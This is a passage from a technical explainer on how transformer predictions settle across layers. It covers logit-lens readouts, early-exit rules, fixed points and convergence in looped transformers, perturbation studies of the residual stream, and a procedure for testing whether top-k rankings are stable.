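The last layers may also make the model less certain. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested on family puzzles, the total probability of the words for relatives rose and then dipped near the end. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, fell and then rose. The researchers suggest that the final layers may be restructuring the distribution to make the model's confidence more accurate.

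A layer can do this without reordering any tokens. Halving all five final scores in the kettle example would lower "tea" from 90 to 66 per cent but keep the tokens in the same order. The first update in the table above shows how a layer could do so by writing in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Late changes can also alter the ranking, as the underscores in Phi-4-Reasoning's final layer show.

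### Similar states do not mean idle layers

States from neighbouring late layers are usually very similar, but this does not show that the layers between them do little. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) explains that the stream is a running total, so each state contains everything in the state before it.

If every layer of a network wrote an update of the same typical size, unrelated to all the others, each layer would add something entirely new. The similarity between an earlier layer l and a later layer m, measured by CKA, would still be l/m, which is 0.75 between layers 60 and 80 and nearly 0.99 between layers 79 and 80.

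Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. It equals the number of layers, L, if the states are all unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. For the imaginary network it is

```
effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)
```

which is below 2 for any number of layers. A low effective depth is thus what one would expect even if no layer were redundant.

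Gahtan and colleagues tested sixteen real models, and fifteen came out lower still, by 20 to 44 per cent. Further comparisons suggest that most of this gap arises because the layers' updates resemble one another. The researchers warn that the gap is not evidence that the models leave their depth unused, since several layers can push in a similar direction and all be needed.

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose layers are wide at both ends of the network and narrower in the middle. These models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters at every size tested, up to 2 billion parameters, or 3 billion for a mixture-of-experts model. At 500 million parameters, they also beat models that only got narrower with depth, so width near the output seems to help.

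But in the standard version of the design, the narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through and has only 30 per cent of the base width. This is well inside the region where Csordás and colleagues found small updates. A model trained this way apparently needs little capacity there, as long as the layers that follow have more. The experiment doesn't show how a model with equally wide layers uses them.

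### How much disturbance a prediction survives

Whether a late update could overturn the top token depends on how far the state can move without changing the prediction. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with the token constraint bound, which estimates how far the final normalized state can move in any direction before the probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε.

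The derivation starts from a small movement Δ. It changes the probability of token v by approximately p(v) · (w(v) − μ) · Δ, where w(v) is the token's row in the output matrix and μ is the average of all the rows, weighted by probability. Adding up the squares over the vocabulary gives a limit on the total change, and hence

```
bound = ε / √( sum over all tokens v of p(v)² · ‖w(v) − μ‖² )
```

If one token has nearly all the probability, μ is almost equal to that token's row and every other p(v) is tiny, so the sum is close to zero and the bound is very large. Another token reduces the bound most when it has a substantial probability and its row is far from the average.

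Liu and colleagues present the bound as a safety margin for the top prediction, but the formula limits changes in probability, not in rank, so a large bound doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. For example, if the tokens' rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and ε is 1, a tie between two tokens gives a bound of 2, and a tie between a hundred tokens gives a bound of about 10. The bound is five times as large for the hundred-way tie because no single probability changes much, but in both cases the slightest change can put a different token first.

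Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the same effect. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and −0.40 with the margin between the top two tokens, so a high bound tended to go with a narrow lead. The bound rose with the margin only on 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, where the correlation was 0.62.

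For rankings, the margin condition gives a more direct measure. If a is the top token and the normalization weights are already part of the rows, the shortest movement of the normalized state that brings another token level with it is

```
distance = smallest value of (z(a) − z(b)) / ‖w(a) − w(b)‖ over all other tokens b
```

This distance is zero for any tie. One could compute it at the saturation layer and compare it with how far the normalized state moves afterwards. If the state moves less than this distance, the top token cannot change, whatever the direction of the movement. If it moves further, the token stays first because of the direction in which the later layers move the state.

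A large bound does not indicate whether the answer is right. On one mathematics problem, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question made it answer wrongly and raised the bound to 47. Another version of the prompt, with no worked examples, produced a wrong answer with a bound above 49,000 and a margin of 11.3. If such a prediction settled early, it would appear very stable despite being wrong.

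### Early exit as a test

Early exit skips the later layers, so it can test whether a prediction needs them. For a single token, an exit that uses the logit lens outputs the lens's top token at that layer, which after the saturation layer is by definition the same as the final one. It is harder to recognize that a prediction has settled without running the layers that would confirm it.

Lioubashevski and colleagues used their task classifier to stop GPT-2 XL at the first layer whose state the classifier assigns to task 2, assuming the top token is fixed by then. They compared this rule with two existing rules on 100 news texts. The softmax rule stops the model when the gap between the top two probabilities is wide enough, and the state rule stops it when two consecutive states are similar enough.

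| Exit rule | Highest accuracy on the next word | Speedup | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task classifier | 40.0% | 1.185 | about 16% |
| State similarity | 37.5% | 1.003 | about 0.3% |
| Softmax gap | 35.9% | 1.126 | about 11% |

The last column assumes that the speedup is the total number of layers divided by the number used. (The paper describes the ratio the other way round, which would give values below 1.)

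The classifier did best on both counts, but the accuracies are puzzling. The state rule skipped almost nothing, so its 37.5 per cent should be close to the full network's accuracy. That would make the classifier more accurate than the full network, even though it skipped a sixth of the layers. This could happen if GPT-2 XL's last layers sometimes change a correct prediction to a wrong one, or if the three rules were not equally well tuned. Either of the other two rules could match the full network's accuracy with a threshold so strict that it never stopped early. The comparison needs the full network's accuracy as a fourth row.

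#### When second place settles late

Lioubashevski and colleagues also checked how often GPT-2 XL's second-ranked token was correct when its top token was wrong. The second token was correct 31.99 per cent of the time when second place had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17.14 per cent of the time when it was still changing at the last layer. They conclude that a token that settles early is a more meaningful alternative, which could be useful for methods that sample from several top tokens.

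The difference is large enough to make the settling layer a useful signal, but it may mostly reflect probability. A second-ranked token with a wide lead over the third probably settles earlier and is right more often. Comparing only second-ranked tokens with similar final probabilities would show whether the settling layer adds information beyond probability.

The two percentages come from different positions, and those where second place changes late are probably harder to predict, so the result also doesn't mean that the last layer makes the second-place token less often correct. Judging the last layer would require comparing the second-place tokens before and after it at the same positions. If the old token was right 10 per cent of the time and its replacement 17 per cent, the late change was an improvement.

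### The "semantic fixed point"

Gu, Qiao and Luo, in *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* (2026), use changes in the hidden state to decide when to stop. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, they found that updates are large and erratic in the early layers, then abruptly become small and point in similar directions. Their rule tracks the size of each update relative to the state and the cosine similarity between consecutive updates, and it stops when both indicate convergence. The rule needs no training, and checking it takes very little computation because it doesn't require a pass through the output matrix.

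On question answering and commonsense reasoning, the rule saved 30 to 35 per cent of the computation and kept over 98 per cent of the full model's accuracy. In the smaller, 32-layer model, this saving is equivalent to skipping roughly the last ten or eleven layers. For these tasks, then, an intermediate state usually contains enough information to produce an equally good answer.

The lay summary of *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* goes further, describing the later state as one that "barely moves" and concluding that the model has settled on its answer and is only carrying it forward. But small updates can still add up, especially when they keep a constant direction. Suppose ten layers each add a vector 3 per cent as long as the state at the exit, at right angles to it. Together they turn the state by about 17 degrees if they all point the same way, but by only about 5 degrees if their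 directions are unrelated.

Alignment would be harmless if the updates all pointed along the state, because they would then only lengthen it, and normalization would remove the effect. The positive cosines in Llama 3.1 70B suggest that part of the movement may be of this kind, but the similarity between consecutive updates cannot distinguish lengthening from a steady turn. Telling them apart would require measuring the angle between the state at the exit and the state at the last layer.

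*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) warns that in looped transformers, a rule based on step size alone can stop too soon when the steps level off in size but keep changing direction. Checking direction as well helps avoid this, but even then the rule detects slow, steady movement, which is a weaker condition than a strict fixed point.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of what the skipped layers do. Two versions of a model can score equally well while answering individual questions differently, as long as the gains and losses balance. Even if every answer stays the same, the lower-ranked tokens and the probabilities may differ. To justify calling the state settled, a study would need to report how often the top token matches the full model's, the top-k overlap, and the divergence between the distributions.

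#### Why another study found such small savings

Wei and colleagues found much smaller savings in the same 7-billion-parameter model. With the same limit on lost accuracy as for Llama3-8B, their exit rule skipped 4.69 per cent of the model's layers on MMLU and 2.13 per cent on school-level mathematics problems.

The two results are compatible. Wei and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to rules that, like theirs, require the logits as a whole to be similar to the final ones. On that reading, the layers that Gu, Qiao and Luo skip change the distribution considerably but have little effect on the answer. The studies also used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

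Savings of a third may be harder to achieve in models newer than LLaMA-2, whose rankings tend to settle later. Wei and colleagues found a similar trend within a single model's training. Early in Pythia-12B's training, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth, but by the end of training it stayed low through the middle layers. Instruction tuning delayed the rise further in Qwen3-4B. Larger models usually scored better on Wei and colleagues' index of suitability for early exit, so model size may offset some of the trend.

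### What later positions read from the skipped layers

The tests so far have concerned the prediction at a single position, but a model also uses the late-layer states of earlier positions when it processes the rest of the text. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value from each position's state in that layer. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is the information they take from it.

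If a token exits at layer 20 of 32, it has no keys or values for layers 21 to 32. As *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) explains, a later token that continues into those layers still has to attend to the earlier one. Early-exit systems therefore have to fill the gap. *River-LLM* (2026) describes three common ways of doing so:

- State propagation copies the exit state into each skipped layer and computes the keys and values from it.
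- Recomputation stores the exit state and runs the skipped layers later, which restores the correct keys and values but gives up some of the savings.
- Masking hides the token from later ones in the layers it skipped. This loses information, and later tokens may have to run through more layers to compensate.

Lioubashevski and colleagues avoided the problem in their exit experiment on GPT-2 XL by letting the states continue through the remaining layers as usual, so later positions had no missing states. Their accuracies therefore measure how well an intermediate state predicts the next word when all the earlier positions have gone through the whole network. They justify this setup by citing earlier work in which copying states had a negligible effect.

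To test the effect on later positions directly, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for every position up to a chosen point in the text and measured what changed after that point. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer hardly affected the computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. This is good evidence that most late layers mainly affect the prediction at the current token, at least on these ten problems.

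However, the experiment removed only one layer at a time, so the other late layers could still supply nearly all of the usual keys and values. An early exit removes every layer after the stopping point. A closer test would run the final position through the whole network, give all earlier positions only propagated states beyond the exit layer, and compare the final position's top-k list with the original.

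Propagation is also a strict test of whether an exit state has settled. Each layer normalizes a state before computing its key and value, so the state's length doesn't affect them. The propagated keys and values are therefore exactly right if the skipped layers would only have lengthened the state. If those layers would have changed its direction, later tokens receive different information, even when the token that exited was correct.

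## Fixed points: what they are and how to test for them

A fixed point of a map F is a state x that F leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. For example, F(x) = 0.5x + 3 has a fixed point at 6, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. Starting from 0 and applying F repeatedly gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and the distance to 6 halves each time.

This fixed point is attracting, meaning every start close enough leads back to it. The map F(x) = 2x − 6 also has a fixed point at 6, but a start at 6.01 moves to 6.02, then to 6.04, and keeps moving away. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains that a model will rarely if ever reach a point like this, because rounding errors push it away.

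A contraction is a map that brings every pair of states closer together by at least a constant factor q, which is below 1:

```
‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ q · ‖x − y‖
```

The first map above is a contraction with q = 0.5. By Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from any start. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map that sends a closed, bounded set without dents or holes into itself has at least one fixed point, but there may be several, and repeating the map may not lead to any of them. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) uses the two theorems to separate whether a fixed point exists from whether a model reaches it.

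A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it has a single map to which these definitions apply. Labovich notes that if the map's only input is the current state, a contraction converges to the same point for every prompt. That would make a poor language model, so many looped models feed the prompt in again at every loop, which gives each prompt its own map and its own fixed point.

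### Why an ordinary transformer has no single map

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the model does not repeat a single map. One could look for fixed points of layer 20 by applying it repeatedly, but the model applies it only once per forward pass. The "semantic fixed point" that Gu, Qiao and Luo report in LLaMA-2 is therefore a stretch of small, steady updates rather than a fixed point.

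Some weaker claims still make sense for such a model:

- From some layer on, the state changes little.
- From some layer on, the readout gives the same result. (In a looped model, Labovich calls a state a joint fixed point if one more loop leaves the readout's output unchanged, even though the hidden state may change.)
- If something disturbs the state, later layers bring it closer to where it would otherwise have been.

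The last claim would follow if every layer were a contraction, but that is not the case. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The eigenvalues of a Jacobian are the factors by which the layer multiplies small disturbances in certain directions, sometimes while rotating them. Every layer expanded some disturbances. Even in Llama's middle layers, where expansion was relatively rare, 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues were expanding.

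### Why a small step is not proof

The easiest quantity to measure is the step, the distance between two consecutive states. If F is a contraction with factor q, each step is at most q times as long as the one before it. Adding up all the steps still to come gives a limit on the distance to the fixed point:

```
remaining distance ≤ (q + q² + q³ + ...) · last step = q/(1 − q) · last step
```

If the last step is 0.01, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most 0.01 for a contraction factor of q = 0.5, 0.09 for q = 0.9 and 0.99 for q = 0.99. A small step therefore doesn't show that the fixed point is close without an estimate of q. The ratio of successive step sizes gives a rough estimate.

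If the map is not a contraction, there may be no limit. Suppose the steps all point the same way and have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The hundredth step is only 0.01, but the next hundred steps together cover another 0.69, and the state's distance from its starting point grows without bound.

Daulbaev and colleagues looked for this problem in FPRM, a looped model that solves puzzles and stops once its steps are small enough. FPRM solved 89 per cent of 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, but applying the map once more at its stopping points always changed the state by at least 0.1 per cent, with a median change of 3.1 per cent.

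That comparison is a little unfair, because FPRM's rule allows a relative change of up to 10 per cent (measured slightly differently), so it didn't need to reach 0.1. The researchers were also presenting a rival design. They got better evidence by letting FPRM run past its stopping point. On one puzzle they examined closely, the change stayed near 1 per cent instead of shrinking. After 8,000 steps on 128 puzzles, a test still found that the map expanded some small disturbances in 75 per cent of cases. The researchers treat this figure as a diagnostic because they did not check it with a more reliable method. Even so, FPRM evidently gives many correct answers from states that are not fixed points.

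Steps can also be small at the beginning. In a language model that Daulbaev and colleagues built, the first steps after the model commits to a new token are small even though the state is far from where it will settle. A rule based only on step size would stop there, so they require a minimum number of steps after each token.

### Four tests

#### Keep iterating

The most direct test is to run the loop far beyond its usual length and measure the distance from each state to the final one. This distance is zero at the last loop by definition, so even a steady drift will appear to converge. If there is a fixed point, the distance should fall early and stay low, and doubling the number of loops should not change the early distances much.

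Many studies check the model's predictions instead of its state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. With ordinary training, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25 per cent. When training backpropagated through only the last two loops, perplexity rose by at most 2 per cent. Steady perplexity is weaker evidence of a fixed point than a steady state is, because the state can keep changing without making the predictions worse.

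Huang and colleagues add a test that uses attention. Normally, in each loop, a token reads the keys and values that earlier tokens computed in the same loop. They replaced these with the keys and values from the earlier tokens' last loop. If the states approach an attracting fixed point, the substitution should matter little, because early errors die out. The substitution raised perplexity by 21 per cent with ordinary training and by at most 3 per cent with the shortened calculation.

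#### Start from different states

If many different starting states lead to the same end state for a given prompt, that is good evidence of a single attracting fixed point. If they lead to several end states, the model may have several fixed points, and the final ranking may depend on the starting state. Some looped models already begin from random noise, so this test needs only a few extra runs. The test cannot show that the answer is right. Daulbaev and colleagues found a few Sudoku puzzles on which their own model settled on a stable but incorrect grid.

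#### Disturb the state and watch for return

A state that has settled at an attracting fixed point should return to it after a small push. The result can depend on the direction and size of the push, so one random push is not enough to test stability. A large push may send the state to a different fixed point even if the first is stable.

#### Check the spectral radius

The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, small disturbances eventually shrink and the point is attracting. If it is above 1, at least one direction leads away from the point. Labovich notes that convergence is very slow when it is exactly 1.

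Even when the spectral radius is well below 1, disturbances can grow at first. Take this invented Jacobian:

```
J = | 0.5   10  |
    |  0    0.5 |
```

Suppose each step multiplies a small disturbance around a fixed point by the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are both 0.5. A disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step and takes eight steps to become shorter than it was at the start. Someone who compared its length at the start and after five steps would wrongly conclude that the fixed point was unstable. The spectral radius also describes only small disturbances around one state, and is of little use if that state is not a fixed point.

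### Three looped models that converge and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied the first test to four models. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 school-level mathematics problems and measured the distance from each layer's state to its state in the last loop.

| Model | Usual loops in training | Prompt fed in at every loop | Result |
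|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | yes | converges |
| Llama, converted to a looped model | 32 | yes | converges |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | yes | converges |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | no | drifts |

In the first three models, the distance fell quickly. Ouro kept drifting, but the difference between its consecutive states also shrank to a low level, so it could easily have passed a test based on step size alone. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so most of the 128 loops are far outside its normal range, and the drift does not show that Ouro works badly at its intended length.

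Convergence of the whole loop does not mean that the state stops moving inside it. Suppose a loop has two layers, B1 followed by B2, and x is a fixed point of the loop, so that B2(B1(x)) = x. Let y = B1(x) be the state between the layers. Then

```
B1(B2(y)) = B1(B2(B1(x))) = B1(x) = y
```

so y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The states x and y can be very different. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers, and they observed it in the three models that converge, where the state passes through the same cycle of points in every loop.

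#### The illusion of convergence

To find out why some designs converge, Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights. All the designs that didn't feed the prompt in again were unstable. Most of those that did were stable, but one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps was not.

One of the unstable designs looked stable under cosine similarity. Its state vector kept growing in length, so each update was small by comparison and barely changed the vector's direction. Blayney and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence". Residual streams tend to grow in ordinary transformers too, so cosine similarity between their late layers may also overstate convergence.

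For rankings, the apparent convergence may be partly real, because the logits settle if the state's direction does. But high similarity between consecutive states doesn't show that the direction settles. If every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the current state, the angle the state turns through on each loop shrinks towards zero, but the sum of these angles grows without limit.

Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae in which the number ρ sets how much of the state carries over directly to the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, the state's length and the perplexity stayed steady well beyond the training maximum of 16 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four models, because those models differ in many ways besides their stability.

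The paper also reports spectral radii between 0.24 and 0.52 for four trained models, including Huginn. These values describe only the linear part of the update, so they are not a substitute for the spectral radius of the full Jacobian. The researchers also warn that this analysis does not hold for Huginn, which normalizes its residual stream.

#### Orbits and sliders

Not every token in Huginn reaches a fixed point. The states of some tokens orbit, and others drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in about 0.02 per cent of tokens, rising to 0.14 per cent with a long system prompt.

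These shares depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye. They counted a token as converged if the cosine similarity to its last state was at least 0.95 in 90 per cent of the loops. A similarity of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit would be counted as a fixed point. A turn of a few degrees can reorder the top tokens, so a ranking could keep changing in a state that the researchers classified as converged.

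### Convergence token by token

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured convergence in the output distribution by computing the KL divergence between the model's prediction after each loop and its prediction after the previous one. The average fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16. The change in the hidden state also shrank.

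A rough calculation suggests that little movement remained. Between loops 8 and 16, the divergence fell by a factor of about 1.7 per loop. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so each change was about 0.77 times the size of the one before. If the changes kept shrinking at that rate, all the later ones together would be at most about 3.4 times the last one. This average may hide tokens that settle more slowly, but the model's loss stayed at 3.20 when Logan doubled the number of loops from 16 to 32.

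Tokens converged at different loops. Logan counted a token as still moving if its divergence was above 0.001. The median token had converged by about loop 6, but 33 per cent were still moving at loop 7, 10 per cent at loop 8 and 0.1 per cent at loop 16. Whitespace converged earliest and content words latest. Huang and colleagues found similar variation in Huginn, where later tokens in a text sometimes converged before earlier ones. They counted a token as converged only if its relative change stayed below 2 per cent for the rest of the run, which excludes tokens that pause and then move again.

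Logan used the divergence as an exit rule that needs no training. Once a token's divergence falls below a chosen threshold, the rule freezes the token and carries its prediction forward. The rule matched the quality of running eight loops for every token with an average of 4.94 loops per token, 38 per cent fewer. A small classifier that Logan trained to predict when a token's top prediction would stop changing needed an average of 7.99 loops to reach the same quality. The exit rule saved no time in the experiment because the program still ran every loop and ignored the unneeded ones. Timing the model at five and eight loops suggested a possible speedup of about 1.5 times.

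Logan's threshold can miss a change in the ranking, because the KL divergence is only 0.0008 when two tokens with probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent trade places. The main results also come from a single training run of a small model with 57 million parameters, and it is uncertain whether larger models converge as smoothly.

### A converged cycle can have changing rankings

Huginn's rankings appear far from settled. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it for 16 loops on 100 simple arithmetic questions. Each loop consists of four blocks, R1 to R4. After the last loop, two more blocks, called the coda, turn the final state into a prediction. They read every state with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through the coda first.

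They tracked the average rank of the token that the model finally predicted. It swung widely from block to block, and the pattern repeated in every loop. With the logit lens, the token ranked much lower after R4 than after most of the other blocks. With the coda lens, the opposite happened, and the token ranked high only after R4. In one example, the two lenses gave these top-five lists for the same states:

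| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output goes to both the next loop and the coda. The coda lens works well there because the model's developers trained the coda on that state.

These swings are compatible with the convergence Blayney and colleagues found. A converged loop of four blocks can have four different fixed points, and a readout may give a different list at each. Suppose the lists after R1, R2 and R3 are identical and the list after R4 shares no tokens with them. Two of the four comparisons between neighbouring blocks then give an overlap of 1, and the other two give 0. Depth stability would stay near 0.5 however long the model ran, even if each block's state repeated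 exactly on every loop.

The solution is to compare each block with the same block in the previous loop. In a fully converged cycle, this comparison gives an overlap of 1 for any readout that stays the same from loop to loop. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether the states in their runs had converged, so the explanation depends on combining two studies that used different prompts. Measuring the distances and the lists in the same run would show whether it is correct.

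### Disturbing an ordinary transformer

Researchers can't keep iterating an ordinary transformer, but they can disturb its state and see what the remaining layers do. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this by mixing the states of two prompts. One was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended with "in" instead. They moved from one prompt's state after the first layer to the other's in 50 steps, running the remaining layers at each step.

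The state after the last layer barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. In models with random weights, the change was close to linear. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

These experiments measure changes relative to the final distance between the two prompts. A flat curve could mean that the later layers shrink the disturbance, which would be a form of attraction. It could also occur without attraction, if the disturbance grows less than the distance between the prompts does.

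Models are also more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others, according to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). The study rotates a state without changing its length and records the "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation that changes a later layer by more than a set amount.

The Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed help explain why random disturbances often seem harmless. Their map for all of Llama's layers combined responded strongly to only about seven of 4,096 directions. A random disturbance has only about 4 per cent of its length in any seven given directions, so one aimed at those seven could have a far larger effect. In OLMo, the number of such directions fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training produces much of this narrowing. These counts only compare directions with one another and do not show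 that disturbances shrink overall.

#### Do disturbed states come back?

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved states of Llama 3.1 8B to new positions and followed them through the next layers. The new positions formed a grid in the plane of the two main directions of variation. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those moved at layer 0 often ended up far from their normal path. Those moved at layer 31, the last layer, did even worse, but they had almost no chance to recover.

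Fernando and Guitchounts describe the behaviour as "akin to a pseudo-attractor". Their caution is justified because they used one standard prompt, and such large moves may not resemble smaller errors. States that look close together in a plane can also differ in thousands of other directions.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested whether the residual stream recovers after a vector is added to it. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed runs returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

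The similarity could recover even if later layers did nothing to correct the disturbance. Suppose the added vector is half as long as the state and at right angles to it, which gives a similarity of 0.89. If later layers make the same additions in both runs until the state is five times as long, the unchanged disturbance is a tenth as long as the state, and the similarity rises to 0.995. The decay along the added vector is better evidence, because growth of the shared state cannot cause it. But the layers may have moved the disturbance into other directions instead of shrinking it. The length of the whole difference between the two runs would show whether it shrank.

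#### Basins around natural states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give the most detailed account so far. They rotated states of Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models through a full circle at constant length, passed every point on the circle through one or more layers, and measured how far the layers spread neighbouring points apart. States from real text lay in regions where the layers spread points relatively little, which the researchers call attracting basins. Between two real states there was usually a barrier where the layers pulled points apart.

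Finlayson and colleagues also made artificial states with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and generally found no barrier between pairs of them. At many layers, the artificial states became shorter, whereas real states usually grew moderately. As the artificial states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real states, which they interpret as gradual error correction.

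Some of the experiments removed all the context except a marker at the start of the text. This addresses an important alternative explanation for recovery, that a disturbed position copies information from undisturbed ones through attention.

The word "attracting" still overstates what the measurements show. The spread can be lower than in the surroundings without being low enough for a contraction. An artificial state that starts to grow like a real one has become more typical, but it has not returned to any particular state. Even if a disturbed run rejoined the undisturbed run exactly, the state it rejoined would still be changing from layer to layer, so the layers would be correcting errors along a path that has no fixed point.

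### Designs that build convergence in

In 2026, several groups proposed looped models designed to converge. Huang and colleagues train a model like Huginn with a varying number of loops, and use the model's prediction errors to adjust how often each number comes up. They also remove the part of the state that points along the prompt's vector before adding that vector again, so the prompt always enters with the same strength. Each change lowered perplexity compared with earlier methods on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

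*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses an ordinary transformer to propose an output vector and a second network to refine it. A numerical solver searches for a fixed point, which is a vector that the second network leaves unchanged. The solver stops when the relative change is small enough or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, so it may stop before converging. During training, the first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until removing the solver had little effect on the results. The design is convenient for studying rankings because every intermediate vector is in the output matrix's input space, so one readout works for all of them.

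Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, modify FPRM so that every token's state has length 1. The state cannot grow, which rules out the kind of illusion that Blayney and colleagues found. They prove that a fixed point exists and that, if the prompt's influence is strong enough, it is unique and every starting state converges to it. The model stops when the angle between the current state and the proposed next state is small for every token. This stopping rule is still a test of step size, and the experiments cover puzzles rather than language.

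Daulbaev and colleagues represent the state at each position as a probability distribution over the possible outputs, along with some extra entries for intermediate work. Such distributions form a closed, bounded, convex set, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists whatever the weights are, but not that the model reaches it. The researchers tested mostly on puzzles, but they also trained a language model with 201 million parameters that performs 24 steps per prediction.

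In this design, the size of a step directly limits how the ranking can change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, and no single probability can change by more than that. The top token therefore keeps its place during a step if

```
p(first) − p(second) > 2 · total variation of the step
```

This covers only one step. If the map is also a contraction in total variation with factor q, the earlier bound extends the guarantee to every later step:

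```
p(first) − p(second) > 2q/(1 − q) · total variation of the last step
```

After a last step of 0.01, a lead of more than 0.02 is enough at q = 0.5, and more than 0.18 at q = 0.9. At q = 0.99, the lead would have to exceed 1.98, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

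## Running a stability test and reading the result

A claim such as "the top five tokens are settled by layer 24" needs a test that could prove it false. The procedure below measures depth stability and wording stability on the same prompts, and it works for any model whose internal states a researcher can read.

### The procedure

1. State the claim in numbers. For example: in layers 24 to 31 of a 32-layer model, the top-five list overlaps with the final list by at least 0.75 on average, and the relative similarity between wordings (0 for a different question, 1 for a trivial edit) is at least 0.8.
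2. Fix the lenses, the layers, k, the similarity measure and the margin below which two tokens count as tied. Use separate development questions for this, and include one fixed lens and one fitted lens.
3. Build a family of prompts for each question: several wordings in the same format, a trivial edit, a version with reversed meaning, and a different question with the same kind of answer.
4. Run every prompt and store the state at its last token after every layer. Check that the logit lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer.
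5. Compute depth and wording stability for each family separately.
6. Compare the results with the control prompts and with untrained copies of the model.
7. Only then measure how far the state still moves. If the model is looped, also run the fixed-point tests.

With s as the similarity measure and L as the last layer, steps 4 and 5 are:

```
for each question q:
    for each prompt i of q:                    # 5 wordings and 3 controls
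        h[i, l] = state at the last token, for l = 0 ... L
        for each lens r:
            T[r, i, l] = top-k list from r(h[i, l])

    for each lens r and each chosen layer l:
        depth[r, q, l]    = mean over wordings i of s(T[r, i, l], T[r, i, L])
        next[r, q, l]     = mean over wordings i of s(T[r, i, l], T[r, i, l+1])
        wording[r, q, l]  = mean over pairs i < j of s(T[r, i, l], T[r, j, l])
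        for each control c:
            control[r, q, c, l] = s(T[r, original, l], T[r, c, l])
```

Storing the states rather than the top-k lists makes it possible to add another lens later without rerunning the model. For 40 families of eight prompts, the states from a 32-layer model with 4,096 entries per state take up only about 173 megabytes as 32-bit numbers.

The results should stay separate by layer until the end of the analysis, because an average over the whole network would hide most of a disagreement in the late layers like those that Yu and colleagues plotted.

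*Silent Dissent* is a useful precedent for step 2. The researchers chose the layers and k on development questions and recorded both in a file before the test runs. They also split the questions by their unstated intermediate entity, so that no entity appeared in both the development and test sets. In one model, their rule for choosing layers picked only layer 62 of 64, a layer at which the two lenses performed equally well, so they wrote a new rule on the development data and kept the old file.

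An earlier part of the same project shows why a test needs a case with a known answer. A coordinator told the model which answer letter to report, regardless of the model's own answer. The lens should have found the model's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so a low score elsewhere in that experiment was uninformative. In the procedure above, the reversed prompts are the case with a known answer, because their lists should differ from the original's by the last layer.

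### An invented data set
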